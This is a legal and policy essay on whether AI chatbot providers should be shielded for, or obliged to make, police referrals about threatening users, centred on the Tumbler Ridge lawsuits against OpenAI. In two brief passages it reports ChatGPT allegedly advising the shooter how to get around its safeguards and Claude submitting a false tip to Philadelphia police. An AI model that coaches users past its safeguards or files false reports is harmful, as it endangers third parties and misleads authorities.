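The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The plaintiffs in the September suits also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. They allege this "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't claim to know it firsthand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely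 false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision, and denied that political or public relations factors played any part (Bond 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

A court might forgive a company whose trained investigators weighed the evidence and made an honest error in a difficult field. The case for making the company pay is much stronger if the investigators reached the right answer and someone worried about publicity overruled them.

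The province's complaint contains eight claims, which match the first eight in one family's suit word for word, according to Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Three of them bear directly on a provider's failure to act:

- Failure to warn law enforcement, the central claim, depends on a court finding that OpenAI had a duty to call the police.
- Negligent undertaking means carelessly performing a task that one has taken on. The province says OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, and did it badly.
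- Negligent entrustment usually applies to someone who lends a car or a gun to a person they know to be dangerous. Here, the allegation is that OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to a user it had already removed for violent misuse.

Other claims concern ChatGPT itself, including claims about its design and an allegation that OpenAI aided the attack by continuing to supply the product. A shield for protective actions wouldn't affect those claims. The undertaking claim depends on what OpenAI promised, as in the suit over Care.com's background checks.

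British Columbia wants to recover its public spending, including the costs of policing, health care, counseling, demolishing the school and building a new one. It hasn't named a figure. In its cases against tobacco and opioid companies, the province could use statutes written to let it recover such costs directly, but in this case it relies on California's ordinary negligence law. Many American courts don't let governments recover the routine cost of public services from a wrongdoer. Sharma thinks this is why the complaint repeatedly calls the costs "extraordinary, non-recurring".

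The suits might have been avoided. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had walked away from mediation and called that inexcusable, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

### OpenAI's answer in court

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company's motions said the case involves the province's police, mental health care, gun rules and schools. The families replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They also have a financial reason to stay there. They say that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules, some of them could recover little more than funeral costs. The province itself has chosen to sue in California, which is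 slightly awkward for OpenAI's argument.

In November, OpenAI asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The free speech argument mostly concerns what ChatGPT wrote, and it is a much weaker answer to the claim that people at OpenAI should have warned the police.

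In an unredacted version of the motion, made public in December, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. It says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. It adds that in the autumn of 2025 she complained about the new version, said she would switch to other AI tools, and cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90% (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*, 2026). The magazine Mother Jones, which obtained some of the conversations, reported that the chatbot also advised her how to get around its safeguards.

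The refusals help OpenAI defend against the claims about its product, but they may hurt its defense against the claim that it failed to warn. A jury might wonder how the system could refuse someone 1,800 times without anyone at the company learning enough to worry. OpenAI's best reply is that refusals are automatic and don't mean a person saw the messages. The company also says it didn't know about the second account until after the attack.

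As of early December, Corley had not ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn, but she ordered most of the chat logs released on December 3. OpenAI had argued that the Stored Communications Act helped justify keeping them sealed. She found that OpenAI hadn't shown the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She was deciding only whether to seal documents, so another judge could still apply the Act to chatbots. But the ruling should worry providers that count on the Act's emergency exception to protect their referrals.

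### What the lawsuits have uncovered

Without the lawsuits, the public would know much less about what happened. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies and its applications' interactions with the shooter, but the company did not comply, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The investigation concerns whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately, including whether its answers could influence behavior. It does not directly address the failure to call the police.

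In the California cases, by contrast, the plaintiffs could quote the chat logs in their filings, and a judge made most of them public within about three months of the September suits. The courts were not solely responsible for the disclosure, since reporters had already published parts of the logs. Still, the court's role is a good argument against any immunity that ends lawsuits at the start. If a judge had to dismiss such cases before the two sides exchanged evidence, outsiders would have to rely on leaks and on what the company chose to say about itself.

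In September, the province's attorney general also looked beyond civil suits and asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). She wanted "a pathway to human accountability for AI's actions". That phrase fits a chatbot that helps to plan an attack better than it fits an employee who decides not to report one, so it's unclear whether the change would create a crime of failing to warn. Bill C-34 would leave threat reporting to guidelines for now.

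### Other people who say a provider should have spoken

Tumbler Ridge is the largest case of this kind, but there are others. Bond counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies, most of them concerning ChatGPT, over suicides, mass shootings and other harms before September 2. The count apparently includes the seven lawsuits that Tumbler Ridge families filed in April.

The California woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her may have the clearest claim. She says OpenAI had deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, knew he was dangerous, and still failed to cut off his access or warn the people named in his chats (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*). Unlike the Tumbler Ridge victims, she could still seek protection. In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), her lawyers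 asked the court to bar him from all OpenAI products and make the company check that he hadn't opened new accounts. The second request addresses the weakness that let the Tumbler Ridge shooter return.

In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's attorney general is running a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the same shooting. His civil suit, filed in June 2026, instead alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and didn't warn its users of the dangers. A duty to warn users about a product is separate from a duty to warn the police about a user, so a court could easily accept one and reject the other.

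### Tarasoff, and what therapists got in return

The families' main argument for a duty to warn comes from a California murder. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They decided he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police. The officers found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

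In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to others must take reasonable care to protect the people at risk. People usually have no duty to protect strangers from someone else, but the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. The campus police also knew of the threat, but they had no duty to warn the victim because they had no such relationship with her or the patient.

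According to Lior, 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 permit them to do so, and four have recognized neither rule. A therapist who stays silent in a doubtful case faces much less legal risk in a state that only permits warnings than in one that requires them.

In 1985, California's legislature put therapists' duty to protect potential victims into a statute and limited their liability. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, a therapist can be liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who then makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police is immune from suit. Many other states also protect therapists from liability for breach of confidence if they disclose a patient's threat in good faith.

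Therapists therefore have a much narrower duty and immunity than banks. The duty covers only a specific kind of threat, and the immunity protects only those who have taken specific steps. A California therapist who notified only the police, as Poddar's doctors did, would not qualify for the immunity.

### How well the analogy fits

OpenAI points out that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. This is a stronger defense under the statute than under the 1976 decision, which rested on the relationship between therapist and patient. Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant killed at the school, argues that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the shooter.

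An obvious difficulty with his argument is that the chatbot had the conversations, while the people who decided whether to call the police had never spoken to her. In that respect, they resembled the campus officers more than the doctors. But OpenAI built both the chatbot and the system that passes alarming conversations to its reviewers, and it could cut off her access at any time. A court might reasonably treat the company as one party that both talked to the user and reviewed the conversations. The more a company encourages people to confide in its product, the easier it becomes for a court to treat it that way.

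In Lior's view, confidentiality gives victims a stronger case for a duty to warn against AI companies than against therapists. *Tarasoff* forces therapists to break their promise to keep secrets. AI companies owe their users weaker duties of confidence, so a duty to warn would conflict less with their existing obligations. Privacy advocates would draw almost the opposite conclusion from those weaker duties.

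Predicting violence is hard even for psychiatrists, and Lior asks how moderators without their training could do it. This objection carries some weight against a duty on every company that runs a chatbot, but less against OpenAI, which employs investigators for this work and now consults mental health and behavioral experts. The test for reasonable care is also whether a competent reviewer with the same messages would have called, so a reviewer can be wrong without breaching the duty.

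The families' biggest problem may be that *Tarasoff* involved a threat against one named woman. The Wall Street Journal reported that the June 2025 messages described scenarios of gun violence, but did not report that they named a person or a school. If a court borrowed the "reasonably identifiable victim" test from California's statute, the families could well lose, even if the court accepted that a chatbot company can owe the same duty as a therapist. Some courts outside California ask only whether harm was foreseeable, which would help the families. Martin's supervisor would have a much stronger case than the families, because Martin identified him and the door he used.

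The last difference is scale, since a therapist sees a limited number of patients while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write about violence for harmless reasons. OpenAI could not meet a duty to notice every danger in their conversations, but the duty would cover far fewer cases if it began only after a human reviewer had read a flagged conversation. Lior considers Tumbler Ridge relatively straightforward because the software had flagged the account and people had reviewed it.

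Judges could reasonably base a narrow duty on *Tarasoff*, but it doesn't oblige them to create one. If the cases move to British Columbia, *Tarasoff* will matter less, because no Canadian court has to follow it.

### Would a call have prevented the attack?

Even if OpenAI had a duty to call the police, the families must show that the call would probably have made a difference. The police already knew of the shooter's mental health crises and had temporarily removed guns from her home.

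OpenAI can argue that another report, eight months before the attack, would have added little to what the police knew. The families can answer that the police knew about the guns and the health crises but not the messages, and that officers who knew about all three might have treated the attacker as a much greater danger. The families' argument seems somewhat better, because OpenAI's information and the police's were more alarming together than separately. But it is still a guess about what those officers would have done, and in Poddar's case the police heard a direct warning about a named woman and let him go.

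### Duties that don't depend on Tarasoff

A legislature can impose a duty without deciding whether a chatbot resembles a therapist. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to make chatbot companies take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their products for child safety and publish the results. The group argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments, and cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

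This proposal is mainly about how companies design chatbots and what the chatbots tell children. It would apply to a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to attack a parent, but it offers little guidance on whether the company should then call the police.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, criticizes letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats, because only people who profit from the product check their safety systems. Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged Canadian ministers to bring chatbots under a new version of the country's online harms bill. A regulator can act before anyone has died, while a negligence suit normally comes afterward, but a regulator's fines don't compensate victims' families.

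### Whether lawsuits are the pressure that works

This case is weaker evidence than it may seem that liability makes companies act. OpenAI wrote its letter promising stronger referrals two months before the families sued in California, and shortly after Canadian ministers called its representatives to a meeting in Ottawa. Its earlier work on the criteria apparently predates the shooting. Political pressure and bad publicity came before the lawsuits, although OpenAI's lawyers may well have expected to be sued.

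That evidence comes from one very prominent company. Ministers don't summon unknown startups, and chief executives don't apologize for deaths that get little news coverage. Lawsuits can reach those cases because a family needs only a lawyer. They also keep pressure on companies after news coverage fades, which may matter more over a decade than in the first few months.

Lawsuits could also push providers to report too much. Forty-one suits over a single decision not to call would frighten any company's lawyers, and large verdicts could inflate referrals the way large fines inflate banks' reports. Lior's narrow duty is meant to avoid this. It would cover only credible threats that a human had already reviewed, so a provider would have little reason to report every angry message.

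### Would protection have changed OpenAI's decision?

Fear of a lawsuit from the shooter probably did not influence OpenAI's decision. OpenAI has not given it as a reason, and the plaintiffs instead blame executives' concern for the company's image.

A second reason is that OpenAI changed its position on reporting the account without any new legal protection. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that the company would now report it. Congress hadn't given OpenAI any new immunity since June 2025, and she didn't ask Canada for any in her letter. If OpenAI could lawfully report the account in 2026, it could most likely have done so in 2025.

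Tumbler Ridge is weak evidence that providers need a shield, though it's reasonable to argue that federal law influenced OpenAI's decision. OpenAI's old test required an imminent risk, which resembled the federal exception for emergencies that can't wait. Its lawyers may have written the test with that exception in mind, and they might have chosen a looser one if the law had more clearly permitted reports of less urgent threats. The exception also covers only American authorities, which could have made calling the Canadian police directly look risky. But OpenAI hasn't mentioned either problem in its public statements about the decision. A shield might still help another provider with more cautious lawyers.

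### A ban without a call

OpenAI took one protective action when it closed the account in June 2025. If a statute had protected the company from "any claim arising from" a good-faith closure, OpenAI would surely have cited it against the families.

The argument for protecting a provider that bans a dangerous user is that it took some action. A ban creates a record that the provider saw the danger, and a plaintiff can use that record against it. The negligent entrustment claim against OpenAI, for example, depends on the company having already removed the shooter once. If banning a user makes a later lawsuit against the provider easier to win, a cautious provider might prefer to send a mild warning, which is weaker evidence that it saw the danger.

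This worry is real but fairly small, because the ban adds little to the evidence. The flag and the reviewers' notes would show what OpenAI knew even if it had left the account open, and a jury would be unlikely to think better of a company that read the messages and did nothing.

Shielding a provider from victims' claims because it closed an account would do much more harm. Closing an account is quick and cheap, and banned users who sue over it nearly always lose. If a ban also defeated victims' claims, a provider could avoid the difficult decision of whether to call the police by banning everyone who worried it. Banning the Tumbler Ridge shooter did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT or alert anyone in the town.

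California therapists don't get that kind of protection, because they must try to reach both the victim and the police. A provider that bans Martin should have a defense if Martin sues over the ban. If his supervisor sues because the provider didn't call, the court should ask whether a careful provider would have called, and treat the ban as only part of what the provider did to keep the supervisor safe.

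## The privacy case against rewarding intervention

Before a provider can warn anyone about Martin, its software has to scan his messages and an employee has to read them. The software also scans the messages of every other user, nearly all of whom pose no danger. A shield would reduce the legal risk to companies of handing private conversations to the police, and a user whom a company reported by mistake would have nobody to sue.

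The critics who raise these concerns have mostly written about police access and mandatory reporting rather than safe harbors, and they disagree about what the law should do instead.

### EPIC's warrant clause

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, wrote the model law *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's issues. Under section 2(3), the government "shall not compel the production of or access to" users' messages and chat logs without a wiretap warrant. Such a warrant is harder to get than the ordinary search warrant police normally need for stored email, because they must also persuade a judge that other methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. In July, two members of Congress introduced a federal version, the *People-First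 Chatbot Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which contains almost the same clause.

The federal bill's clause on chat logs limits only what the government may compel, so it would not stop a provider from deciding by itself to call the police about Martin. Voluntary emergency referrals would remain as lawful as they are now. EPIC (2026) describes the clause much too broadly when it says the bill "prevents companies from providing law enforcement access to chat logs without a warrant".

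The clause has no emergency exception, so if it did what EPIC describes, a provider could not send a user's messages to the police even when the user planned to kill someone within the hour. A legislature that wanted to restrict voluntary disclosure would have to write an exception for emergencies.

As drafted, the clause might make voluntary disclosure more important. Suppose the provider sends the police three of Martin's messages, and the officers want the rest of the conversation to check whether he is writing a novel. They could apply for a wiretap warrant or ask the provider to share it voluntarily. A shield would remove one of the provider's main legal reasons to refuse, so anyone who supports EPIC's clause has good reason to oppose a broad shield.

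The model bill also restricts "profiling", which includes using chats to classify someone's behavior, but exempts processing for "user safety". A filter that looks for suicidal users fits the exemption, but one that looks for threats against Martin's supervisor fits less clearly, because the supervisor isn't a user. Yet the bill would make providers liable for injuries their chatbots cause to users, even if they took all reasonable care, which gives them a strong reason to monitor conversations more closely.

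### Three Canadian objections

Owen and Hayes, of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University, want a regulator to oversee chatbots but don't want police reports to be the main remedy. They argue that mandatory reporting would make companies "surveil and disclose private user interactions" on a scale that is hard to reconcile with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and that it would help only once harm was imminent. They would rather require companies to assess risks, publish plans for reducing them and design their products with minors in mind.

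They consider OpenAI's worry about sending police to a young person's door "not entirely unreasonable", but object to the company deciding alone how much weight to give it. Their argument therefore counts much more against a shield that lets each company set its own threshold for calling the police than against one whose threshold is set by a regulator. Safer design also has limits. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT repeatedly refused the Tumbler Ridge shooter's requests, but the refusals alerted nobody in the town.

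In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way*, Geist opposes Owen and Hayes's recommendation to extend Canada's earlier online harms bill to chatbots. That bill exempted private messages and, with a narrow exception for child sexual abuse, didn't require services to search for harmful content. The government included those limits after critics attacked a 2021 proposal for proactive monitoring and rapid reports to the police. Geist argues that a chatbot prompt, which normally only the user and the company can see, is more like a text message or a search query than a public post. He wants a law that makes companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

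His comparison with text messages isn't perfect, since a phone company only carries a text while a chatbot company's software has to process the message to answer it. But most users probably don't expect an employee to read it as well. Disclosure would at least tell them this can happen, though it would do little for Martin once a reviewer had misread him.

Luke Neilson, vice president of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, objects to much more of the regulation. In an Epoch Times article about Bill C-34, he argues that a company can't find the conversations it must interrupt without examining a vast number of lawful ones. He expects vague duties and large penalties to make companies send doubtful cases to the police, who would receive messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to get.

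Neilson is right about the monitoring, because a chatbot can't interrupt a threat that its software hasn't detected. He is less convincing about the police, because the bill sets no penalty for deciding against a referral. He also suggests that the "crisis intervention service" in the bill could mean the RCMP, but the bill requires the chatbot to direct the user to the service, not to send the conversation there. His prediction would become more plausible if Parliament later made referrals compulsory and gave companies immunity for them, as the US has done with banks.

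### When a company searches for the government

In the United States, government pressure to monitor users can also damage criminal cases. The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before searching someone's private papers, but it restricts only the government. If a company searches on its own initiative and hands over what it finds, the police may usually look at the same material without a warrant. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees had opened a damaged package and found bags of white powder. The Supreme Court held that federal agents could reopen it because they learned nothing that the employees hadn't already learned.

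This rule doesn't apply if the company acted as the government's agent. Otherwise, the police could avoid the warrant requirement by getting companies to search on their behalf. Courts normally exclude evidence from an unlawful search, along with anything the police found because of that evidence. A prosecutor could then lose the case against someone who was planning a murder.

A company can become a government agent even if the law doesn't order it to search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railroads to drug-test some workers and allowed them to test others. The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to the optional tests because of the government's "encouragement, endorsement, and participation", noting that the rules had removed the legal barriers to testing and that the government wanted to share the results. A safe harbor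 for referrals also removes legal barriers, and the government would presumably want the results.

The best-known decision about online reports is the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016). AOL's filter matched one of an email's four attached images to a known child abuse image. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four images without a warrant. Judge Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that NCMEC was a governmental entity or at least the government's agent. Congress funded it and had given it law enforcement powers that no private citizen has. The analyst's search also went further than AOL's, because nobody at AOL had opened the email.

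The court did not hold that AOL was a government agent. Despite Ackerman's victory, the Tenth Circuit allowed the evidence in 2020 under an exception for searches made in good faith.

A provider that reported Martin would send his messages straight to the police, so a government body would clearly have received them. *Ackerman* would affect how much the officers could read without a warrant. If the provider's reviewer had read the whole conversation, the officers could probably read it too. If the reviewer had read only three messages but sent the entire account, the officers might need a warrant to read the rest.

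### Reports that no employee has checked

Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software reported without human review. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), Google's system had sent 19 reports about a man's videos, and nobody at the company had looked at them. The court noted that two appeals courts let police open a file without a warrant if it exactly matches one that a person has already reviewed, while three others require a warrant. The Eleventh Circuit had sided with the police three weeks earlier, in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026).

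The D.C. Circuit didn't resolve the dispute. It assumed that the detective had violated the Constitution by opening the first few videos, but allowed the evidence because a magistrate judge had later told him that he didn't need a warrant. As in *Ackerman*, the constitutional problem didn't free the defendant. But prosecutors can't count on such an exception every time, especially once a court in their area has clearly ruled that police need a warrant.

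Automated reports of threats would be harder to defend than those of known images. A matching fingerprint shows that a file is a copy of one a person has already judged, while a classifier only estimates what Martin meant. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had accepted even an inexact image match as a private search.

These rules matter only if users have a constitutional right to privacy in their chats. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found that no federal court appeared to have decided whether they do. Under an older doctrine, people lose protection for information they voluntarily give to a third party, such as a bank. The Supreme Court limited that doctrine in June in *Chatrie v. United States*. It held that police conduct a search when they demand a person's phone location records from a technology company,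 according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Lower courts could easily say the same about people who use chatbots.

A provider's terms of service might not change this. The Fourth Circuit held in March that users who let a company scan their files still have Fourth Amendment protection against the government, according to ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026).

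### Why a voluntary shield is safer than a duty

A law that ordered AI companies to scan chats for threats would create the greatest constitutional risk. In *Skinner*, the government conceded that railroads acted as its agents when they carried out the mandatory tests.

A duty to report only what a company has already found is safer, and most courts have accepted it for child abuse images. In *State v. Rauch Sharak* (2026), Wisconsin's highest court relied on a sentence in the federal reporting statute saying that providers don't have to search. The Second Circuit similarly refused to treat the messaging service Kik as an agent, because the defendant hadn't shown that NCMEC gave it "significant encouragement" to scan, according to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Clarifies That Independent Actions Taken by ECSPs to Rout Out*. But in a June brief to the Supreme Court, the privacy group PPSA (2026)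 argued that a government mandate coerces companies into reporting. The threat of a fine also gives a company a practical reason to look more carefully, even if the statute doesn't require it to look at all.

A voluntary shield is safer still, because a company can ignore it without penalty. Some risk remains under *Skinner*, but the railroad rules in that case did much more than remove legal barriers. They set the conditions for testing and barred workers who refused from doing the job. A law that only bars some suits over voluntary reports probably doesn't encourage companies enough to make them government agents. The risk would rise if the law protected only companies that scanned every conversation or searched for items on a government list.

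None of this helps an innocent person much. Suppose officers wake Martin at six in the morning, find his manuscript and leave. There will be no trial, so a court will have no evidence to exclude. The Fourth Amendment gives him no claim against a provider that acted privately, and the officers may well have immunity. A suit against the provider for defamation, negligence or breach of privacy may be his only realistic remedy, and a shield for referrals would bar that suit or make it much harder to win.

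### People whom companies reported

Kashmir Hill reported the best-documented mistake in The New York Times in 2022. In 2021, a San Francisco father photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures ahead of a video appointment. His phone backed the photos up to Google, whose software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. He lost his email, his family photos and his phone number, which Google also supplied. The police obtained his searches, location history and messages, and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account.

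According to Hill, a human moderator would have checked the photographs before Google made the report. But the moderator wouldn't have known about the nurse's request. In the Verizon case, the vendor allegedly lied about having viewed the file. Human review can fail because the reviewer lacks context or because nobody does it.

The chatbot cases are less clear. At least three conversations reached the police between August and early October 2026, according to *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* (Downing, 2026). The Florida woman allegedly wrote on September 26 that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and said the next day that she had a new gun, according to *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026). It is hard to blame a reviewer for reporting that. The court set her arraignment for November 2.

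The criminal charge is more troubling than the referral. Florida's law covers written threats of a mass shooting that someone sends in a way that another person may view. If the woman thought of her chats as a diary that only a machine would see, the company's monitoring may have made her private writing a possible crime. A court could decide that typing to a chatbot doesn't meet the definition, but she could make that argument only after being arrested.

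Even a referral that leads to a conviction can contain false information. The Florida man who pleaded guilty after threatening his former girlfriend had told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, according to 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. The police could check his chats against other evidence, but a reviewer at an AI company usually has only the chats. The Brazilian farmer's guilt is still in dispute, so no one can yet say whether that report was a mistake.

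AI systems can also make false reports themselves. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) describes how Claude submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website, which filtered it out as spam before it reached detectives. No provider had decided to report a user, so this wasn't a referral in the usual sense, but a carelessly written safe harbor for "reports to the police" might cover it.

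A police visit can do harm even without an arrest. *National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police in the United States* (Ward et al., 2024) examined shootings from 2015 to 2020 and found that injuries were especially likely to be fatal when the incident involved a well-being check or a behavioral health need. The study covers only people whom police shot, so it doesn't show how dangerous an average check is, and the risk of a shooting is surely small. But officers responding to an AI company's referral are often visiting someone in distress after being told to expect violence.

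### Users who stop asking for help

Some people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts because they want to stop having them. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article about the Florida man, warns that fear of monitoring may lead such users to censor themselves, so nobody learns they need help. OpenAI treats suicidal users differently and doesn't refer them to the police, but a frightened person may not know or trust that.

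The Florida man began by talking about his breakup and only later described killing his former girlfriend. If he had expected a report, he might have kept quiet, and OpenAI would have had nothing to send to the FBI. Heavy reporting could therefore reduce the number of dangerous people whom providers can detect or calm down.

The closest evidence comes from therapy. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards 2014) compared homicide rates across US states as they adopted different versions of the *Tarasoff* rule on warning about dangerous patients, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5%. Patients might have hidden their intentions, or therapists might have avoided dangerous patients. This is one study, and states differ in many ways that affect their homicide rates. A safe harbor that leaves reporting optional might also deter fewer people from speaking openly than a duty would,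 but users would have trouble telling the difference because they would see the same headlines about arrests.

### What a narrow trigger would and wouldn't fix

Supporters of a shield can answer many of these objections by limiting it. The law could protect a referral only if there was a credible threat to someone's life and a trained person had read the messages in context. Companies would then get no protection for indiscriminately forwarding angry messages. Reviewers would have a reason to look for Martin's chapter headings, and the police would have a stronger constitutional position because a person had already read the material they received.

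Even if a narrow trigger limits what companies report, the software still has to check everyone's conversations to find a few hundred cases. Human review adds another intrusion, because every false alarm that a reviewer dismisses is a private conversation that a stranger has read. EPIC's clause wouldn't prevent this, because it restricts only the government. Geist's disclosure rule would only tell users about it.

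The trigger may not stay narrow either. Congress loosened the emergency exception a year after writing it, and OpenAI has relaxed its own criteria since June 2025. Both changes may have been sensible, but a user who confides in a chatbot today can't know what standard a reviewer will apply to the conversation next year.

A legislature could reduce the remaining intrusion by making companies delete dismissed flags and tell users that someone had read their messages. Martin would then learn that an employee had gone through his novel looking for a murder plan, which would give him a better chance to complain but might also lead him to stop writing.

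## Whether providers go too far: the arithmetic and the evidence

Nobody at the provider can know whether Martin means what he writes. A reviewer can only judge how likely it is, and the company then has to choose which mistake it would rather risk. A shield reduces what the company stands to lose by acting wrongly, and a duty to report increases what it stands to lose by missing a real threat. The arithmetic below shows how much each could change the company's decision. The worked examples use illustrative dollar amounts, detection rates and numbers of plotters, but the studies and company figures that follow are real.

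### When acting becomes the cheaper choice

Let p be the chance that a threat is real, a the provider's cost of acting wrongly, and m its cost of missing a real threat. If the provider acts, it expects to lose (1 − p) × a. If it does nothing, it expects to lose p × m. Acting is cheaper whenever p × m is greater than (1 − p) × a, which rearranges to

p > a / (a + m).

Suppose a mistaken police report costs the provider $50,000 on average and a missed attack costs it $5 million. The provider calls the police when it thinks the chance that Martin is serious exceeds $50,000 / $5,050,000, or about 1%. If a new law cuts the cost of a mistaken report to $1,000, that threshold falls to about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000.

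The formula is crude because it assumes that the company cares only about money and that calling the police about a real plotter saves it all of m. Each protective action also has its own costs. Closing a free account costs a company almost nothing, so the formula predicts that providers will close accounts on much weaker evidence than they need to call the police. Providers report millions of bans and hundreds of referrals, which fits that prediction.

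The next table shows the effects of a shield and a duty, separately and together. Without a duty, a missed attack costs the provider $100,000, mostly from bad publicity. A duty raises that to $5 million by adding fines and damages.

| Law (illustrative figures) | Cost of a mistaken report (a) | Cost of a missed attack (m) | The provider reports above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $50,000 | $100,000 | 33% |
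| Shield for reporting | $1,000 | $100,000 | 1% |
| Duty to report | $50,000 | $5 million | 1% |
| Both | $1,000 | $5 million | 0.02% |

With neither rule, the provider would not report a man who had a one-in-four chance of attacking someone. Either rule alone lowers the threshold to 1%. The two rules have equal effects only because each changes the cost it acts on by a factor of fifty. With both, the provider is in the same position as the banks that report customers they barely suspect. A shield against victims' claims raises the threshold because it lowers m.

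Whether a threshold is too low depends on losses that don't appear in the company's accounts. Martin bears most of the harm of a mistaken police visit, and the provider pays for it only if he sues. Suppose such a visit does $20,000 of harm, and a call about a real plotter prevents $2 million of harm on average, allowing for the calls that achieve nothing. A legislator who counted everyone's losses would want providers to call when the chance that a user is a real plotter reaches about 1%. On these numbers, a provider with neither rule calls far too rarely, a provider with one of them has about the right threshold, and a provider with both has a threshold fifty times too low. Other numbers would give other answers, but a legislator can't choose a sensible shield without knowing what victims can already claim.

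### The costs that survive a shield

A shield can't reduce *a* to zero. The provider still has to pay its reviewers, handle complaints and hire lawyers to show that it met the shield's conditions. Users could still sue in a country without a shield, or over a report the provider knew was false if the shield excludes such reports. News of a bad mistake might also drive away people who confide in the product.

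These remaining costs protect some users much better than others. A provider that wrongly suspends a large business customer could lose years of fees, so it has a reason to be careful with that customer under any law. It has much less reason to be careful with Martin, since wrongly banning him would lose it only one subscription.

A shield can also make a careful investigation cost the provider more than it saves. Suppose the provider thinks there is a 5% chance that Martin is dangerous, and a full investigation would cost $2,000 and settle the question. Without a shield, reporting him straight away has an expected cost of 95% × $50,000, or $47,500, so the investigation is well worth the money. With a shield, the expected cost is 95% × $1,000, or $950, so the provider would save money by reporting him and leaving the police to investigate. It would still be worth having a reviewer spend ten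 minutes on the conversation, because that costs less than $950, but the provider would have little reason to go further.

### One flag in a thousand

A flagged user is usually much less likely to be dangerous than the detector's accuracy suggests. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100 million users are planning an attack, and its detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That produces 99 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so roughly one flag in a thousand is correct.

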